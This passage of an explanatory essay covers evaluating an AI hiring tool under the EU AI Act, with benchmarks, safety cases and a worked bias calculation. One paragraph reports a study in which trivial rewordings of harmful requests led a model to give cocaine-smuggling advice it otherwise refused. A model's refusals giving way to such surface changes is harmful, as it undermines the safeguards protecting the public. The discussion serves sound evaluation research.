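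*Article 15* requires the tool to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. The firm must state in the instructions for use how accurate the tool is and how it measured this, so an employer should get a figure for the tool itself. The article also requires robustness, including resistance to errors that arise when people interact with the tool. Providers of models with systemic risk have separate robustness duties under Article 55, but meeting those doesn't fulfil the firm's duties under Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both sets of provisions.

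The firm then carries out the conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements. Under Article 43, makers of recruitment tools do this by "internal control", the procedure in Annex VI, without an outside body. The firm therefore sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and declares that it has passed. This is weak assurance, but the Commission can later require outside assessment, which some biometric systems already need. AI in regulated products goes through the product's usual procedure, with the AI requirements added.

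A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Article 72* also requires the firm to check that the tool still complies after the sale, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. Some of this data comes from employers. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

The firm can't do all this without the company that supplies its model. *Article 25* requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the purpose is to let makers of high-risk systems comply fully even when they rely on other companies' components. The 2026 amendments added AI models by name to the list of things the rule covers and introduced fines for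 breaking it. The rule also covers general-purpose models with free and open-source licences, although it is hard to see how a firm that downloads one would get its maker to sign an agreement.

An employer could also become the provider of a high-risk system by accident, and take on the provider's duties, if it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener. The chatbot's original provider must help, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the terms of use say this, the employer could be left with all the duties and very little information.

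### COMPL-AI

In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to connect model benchmarks to the Act. They turned the Act's broad principles, such as robustness and fairness, into technical requirements, chose benchmarks for the requirements they could measure, and tested 12 language models. One of the bias benchmarks was BBQ, the set of questions about invented people.

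Reuters called the result an "EU AI Act checker". It reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average score, 0.89 out of 1, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 for discriminatory output. The researchers more modestly presented the framework as a first step and as their own technical interpretation of the Act. They found shortcomings in the benchmarks as well as in the models. The European Commission also welcomed the framework as a first step, but this did not amount to approval.

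The mapping is useful because it turns vague legal terms into requirements an engineer can test, and shows where no good test exists. The scores are harder to use because many of the underlying requirements apply to high-risk systems, while the scores describe models that aren't tied to a particular use. An average score is especially misleading in law, because good cybersecurity doesn't make up for discrimination.

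COMPL-AI scores still have no legal force, and good scores don't give a product the presumption of conformity that meeting a harmonised standard would. The 2024 scores are also for models that newer models have overtaken. But the hiring firm could use the framework as a checklist of things to test in its own tool.

### The comparison with car crash tests

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI regulation wrongly relies on benchmarks as if they worked like car crash tests. Engineers know how speed, acceleration and construction affect a crash, so they can predict that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a similar theory for language models, and a model that refuses a harmful request may answer the same request with different punctuation.

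To show this, the researchers took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark that draws its categories from government regulations and company policies. They wrote 20 versions of each, changing details such as capital letters and the wording of the introduction but not the request itself. They gave these to 11 models and had GPT-4o-mini judge the 35,200 responses. One small model, Qwen2-7B, refused one version of a request to explain how to smuggle cocaine but gave advice in response to another.

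For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. A range of 5 points across 20 versions isn't very alarming, since a model can also give different answers to an identical prompt. The paired comparisons are better evidence that trivial changes matter. Most pairs of versions didn't differ detectably, but for a typical model 24% had significantly different results, compared with the 5% that chance alone would produce.

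Stanovsky and colleagues rightly conclude that no benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave after deployment without a breakthrough in understanding how models work, but regulators often accept less than a guarantee. They approve medicines after clinical trials even when scientists only partly understand how the medicines work. Similarly, a firm that tests its tool on a random sample of the applications it will receive can estimate the tool's error rate without a theory of the model. Without a theory to predict how the tool will behave in conditions outside the sample, the firm has to keep monitoring in case the applications change. The argument is therefore much stronger against a fixed public benchmark than against a representative test of a product.

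The comparison with cars also supports testing the whole AI product, though people who make the comparison often want a different conclusion. Crash tests use the whole car, and excellent results from testing the engine alone wouldn't persuade anyone to skip them.

The paper is also a little unfair to the Act, because it cites the 2021 proposal. The final law requires tests suited to a system's purpose, followed by monitoring. Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify applications instead of relying on benchmarks. High-risk applications would need a human in the loop and audits of their real outputs, and lower-risk ones would need clear warnings. Auditing real outputs is a good idea, but a human in the loop needs testing like any other component, because recruiters may approve whatever the tool recommends. The researchers recognise this danger and call for work on interfaces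 that keep the human expert engaged.

### Parts developed on stated assumptions

Carmakers do use evidence about components, but under rules that say when it counts. Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and describes how to handle it:

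1. The supplier assumes a use for the part and the safety requirements that would follow from it.
2. It develops and tests the part against those requirements.
3. It gives the carmaker the evidence together with the assumptions.
4. The carmaker checks the assumptions against the actual car. If one is false, it has to change the car or the part, or show that the mismatch does no harm.

Suppose a supplier shows that a braking chip recovers from every fault within 10 milliseconds, as long as a separate circuit restarts it when it freezes. In a car without that circuit, the test results are still true, but they no longer support the claim that the brakes will recover in time.

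A model provider could similarly report that its model extracts employment dates correctly from 98% of documents, assuming the documents are in English, contain no scanned pages and are processed by a particular version of the model with particular settings. The hiring firm would then confirm each assumption or run its own test. The written agreement under Article 25 would be a natural place to list the assumptions.

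Assumptions that nobody checks add up quickly. If a claim depends on five of them, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they aren't. A firm that has a good reason to believe each assumption may still have a rather poor reason to believe the claim.

The method works less well for models than for chips, because engineers mostly know what can make a chip fail. Stanovsky and colleagues' results suggest that a model provider couldn't list everything that affects whether a model refuses a request, since even capitalization might. The method is therefore best for narrow claims that a firm can check easily, such as which file formats the model reads or how accurately it extracts dates. A claim such as "the model is unbiased" would need so many assumptions that the firm might as well test its own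 tool.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. The writer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to support with evidence. A reader can then see which claims depend on a model test and which have no evidence.

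*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, applies the method to advanced AI. It describes four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't able to, other measures would stop it, it wouldn't do so even if it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, works through an argument of the first kind for cyber-attacks. It starts with the main claim, then covers the ways an attacker could do harm, the tasks that stand in for those attacks, the test conditions and the results. A critic can challenge any step, for instance by arguing that the tasks are much harder than a real attack, so a model could fail them and still be dangerous.

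In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before release. Both support OpenAI's own decisions about its models. The hiring firm might cite a safety case as evidence that the model is hard to misuse, but it would need a separate case for the tool, with claims about applicants and recruiters.

A safety case can also be badly made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found the case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades. A firm that starts by assuming its model is one of the safest available could easily make the same mistake. Someone outside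 the firm should try to refute the case before anyone relies on it.

### A CV-screening tool with an unbiased model

Suppose the hiring firm's model shows almost no difference between two groups, A and B, on a general bias test. The firm then runs its complete tool on 2,000 past applications, half from each group. The tool selects 300 applicants from group A (30%) and 210 from group B (21%).

The 9-point gap is about 4.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 applicants from each group, the same gap would have been 1.5 standard errors, and the firm might have dismissed it. Group B's selection rate is 70% of group A's. Under American guidelines from 1978, a rate below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. EU law sets no such threshold, and the test is whether an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether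 the employer can justify that.

The tool and the bias test can both be working correctly. Suppose the firm's instructions tell the model to prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment. In either group, the tool selects 36% of applicants with an unbroken record and 12% of the rest. But 75% of group A have an unbroken record, compared with 37.5% of group B. The selection rates are then

group A: 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 12% = 30%

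group B: 0.375 × 36% + 0.625 × 12% = 21%.

The gap between groups arises even if the model has no information about which group anyone belongs to. Two people with the same employment history have the same chance, so even a test with pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or an age would find no bias. Buying a model with a better bias score wouldn't help, because the gap comes from an instruction and the applicants' histories.

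The firm still has to find out whether the instruction helps employers choose better people. Suppose experienced recruiters had judged 300 applicants from group A and 280 from group B to be qualified. Of these, the tool selected 240 from group A and 168 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants who were qualified | 240 of 300 (80%) | 168 of 210 (80%) |
| Qualified applicants whom the tool selected | 240 of 300 (80%) | 168 of 280 (60%) |

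An employer who looks only at the shortlist will see equally good candidates from both groups. The unfairness is in who gets left off, since qualified applicants from group B are twice as likely to be excluded. If the recruiters also disliked employment gaps, they probably overlooked some good applicants from group B, which would put the true figure for that group below 60%.

Guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), gives the example of a hiring tool, for which evaluators might prioritize recall, the share of deserving candidates that the tool finds. Here the overall recall of 70% looks acceptable but hides the difference between 80% and 60%. The guidance also recommends breaking results down by category, and for a hiring tool the categories should include groups of applicants.

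To do that, the firm has to know which group each person belongs to, and this information is often sensitive. The European Union's 2026 amendments let providers and deployers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

The firm can now sort its claims by how much the model's results contribute to them.

| What the firm can do | Claims |
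|---|---|
| Carry over from the model | This model version got this score on the bias test; it accepts documents up to a certain length; it has certain known weaknesses |
| Carry over after confirming assumptions | The tool extracts dates accurately, if its CVs resemble the provider's test documents; the bias score applies to the model in the tool, if the same version answers with the same settings |
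| Test afresh | Selection rates and recall for each group and kind of job; whether the same CV gets the same score twice; what recruiters do with the ranking; the accuracy figure in the instructions for use |

Confirming an assumption can take much less work than repeating the whole evaluation. To reuse the provider's 98% figure for dates, the firm could check 200 of its own CVs. If it finds around four errors, the provider's figure probably applies. If it finds 20, perhaps because many applicants use two-column layouts, the figure doesn't apply and the firm has to fix the problem.

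Together, the bias result and the pairs of CVs also suggest that the firm should look for the fault in its own instructions before looking for it in the model. Singapore AISI recommends testing components separately in this way when a system underperforms.

Suppose the firm deletes the instruction and tests the tool on 2,000 new applications. The tool now selects 28% of group A and 26% of group B. This 2-point gap is about one standard error, so the firm has no good evidence of a remaining difference. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 6 points, so if the firm set its limit at 5 points, it hasn't shown that the tool meets that limit. Showing this would take about 1,700 applicants from each group if the rates stayed the same.

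If the tool passes, the firm can make a statement with all five parts. It can say that this version of the tool, with this dated version of the model, has a gap of less than 5 points when it ranks applicants for these office jobs, and that this holds until the model, the instructions or the kind of applicant changes. The firm is responsible for the statement. The statement doesn't cover applicants for nursing or warehouse jobs, and it covers only one of the tool's risks.

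### The cost of testing products

A supporter of model-level testing could reply that this is far too expensive. A provider can run a bias test once, and thousands of firms can use the result. A recruiter who needs six minutes per application would take 200 hours to assess 2,000 of them. Doing this for ten kinds of job would take 2,000 hours, and the firm might have to repeat much of the work whenever it changed the model. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, so strict requirements might leave employers with fewer tools to choose from.

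Results for different products are also hard to compare. Suppose another employer uses the original tool, with the instruction about employment gaps, and 60% of its applicants in both groups have unbroken records. The tool then selects

0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 12% = 26.4%

of each group. The same tool has a 9-point gap at one employer and none at the other. A buyer who compared two tools that different employers had tested might learn more about the applicants than about the tools. Singapore AISI accepts that results depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare across deployments. It calls for shared reporting standards, and describes good benchmarks for particular sectors as an open challenge.

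These are real drawbacks, but model benchmark results are easy to compare partly because the benchmark leaves out the applicants and instructions that produced the gap. A better compromise would be to require every maker of a hiring tool to run its complete product on a shared set of realistic, anonymised applications. An independent body could pay for the recruiters' assessments once and keep the set private so that firms couldn't adjust their tools to it. Buyers could then compare tools on the same applicants. Each employer would still need a local test, but that test could focus on what was unusual about its own jobs and applicants.

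Firms can also save money by testing in stages. Singapore AISI advises evaluators with few resources to begin with a small, focused sample, which can reveal obvious problems before they pay for a larger one. It also accepts public benchmarks as a starting point. But a small sample is a poor basis for a certificate, because it would often miss a gap as large as the one between 30% and 21%.

Singapore AISI recommends little or no tolerance for failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs on average. For the hiring firm, these might include rejecting someone because their CV mentions pregnancy. If a test finds even one case, the firm should fix the cause and test again. Where there is no natural pass mark, the guidance suggests comparing the system with its earlier version, with similar systems or with people doing the same work. If an employer's recruiters used to select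 30% of group A and 18% of group B, even the original tool would have been an improvement. That could be a good reason to prefer it to the old method, but the employer would still have to justify the remaining gap.

The law makes some allowance for cost. Under the 2026 amendments, small and medium-sized firms can provide simplified technical documentation, and the Act scales quality management to the size of the organisation. A small firm's tool still has to meet the same requirements as a large firm's, because the size of the firm doesn't change how much a rejected applicant loses.
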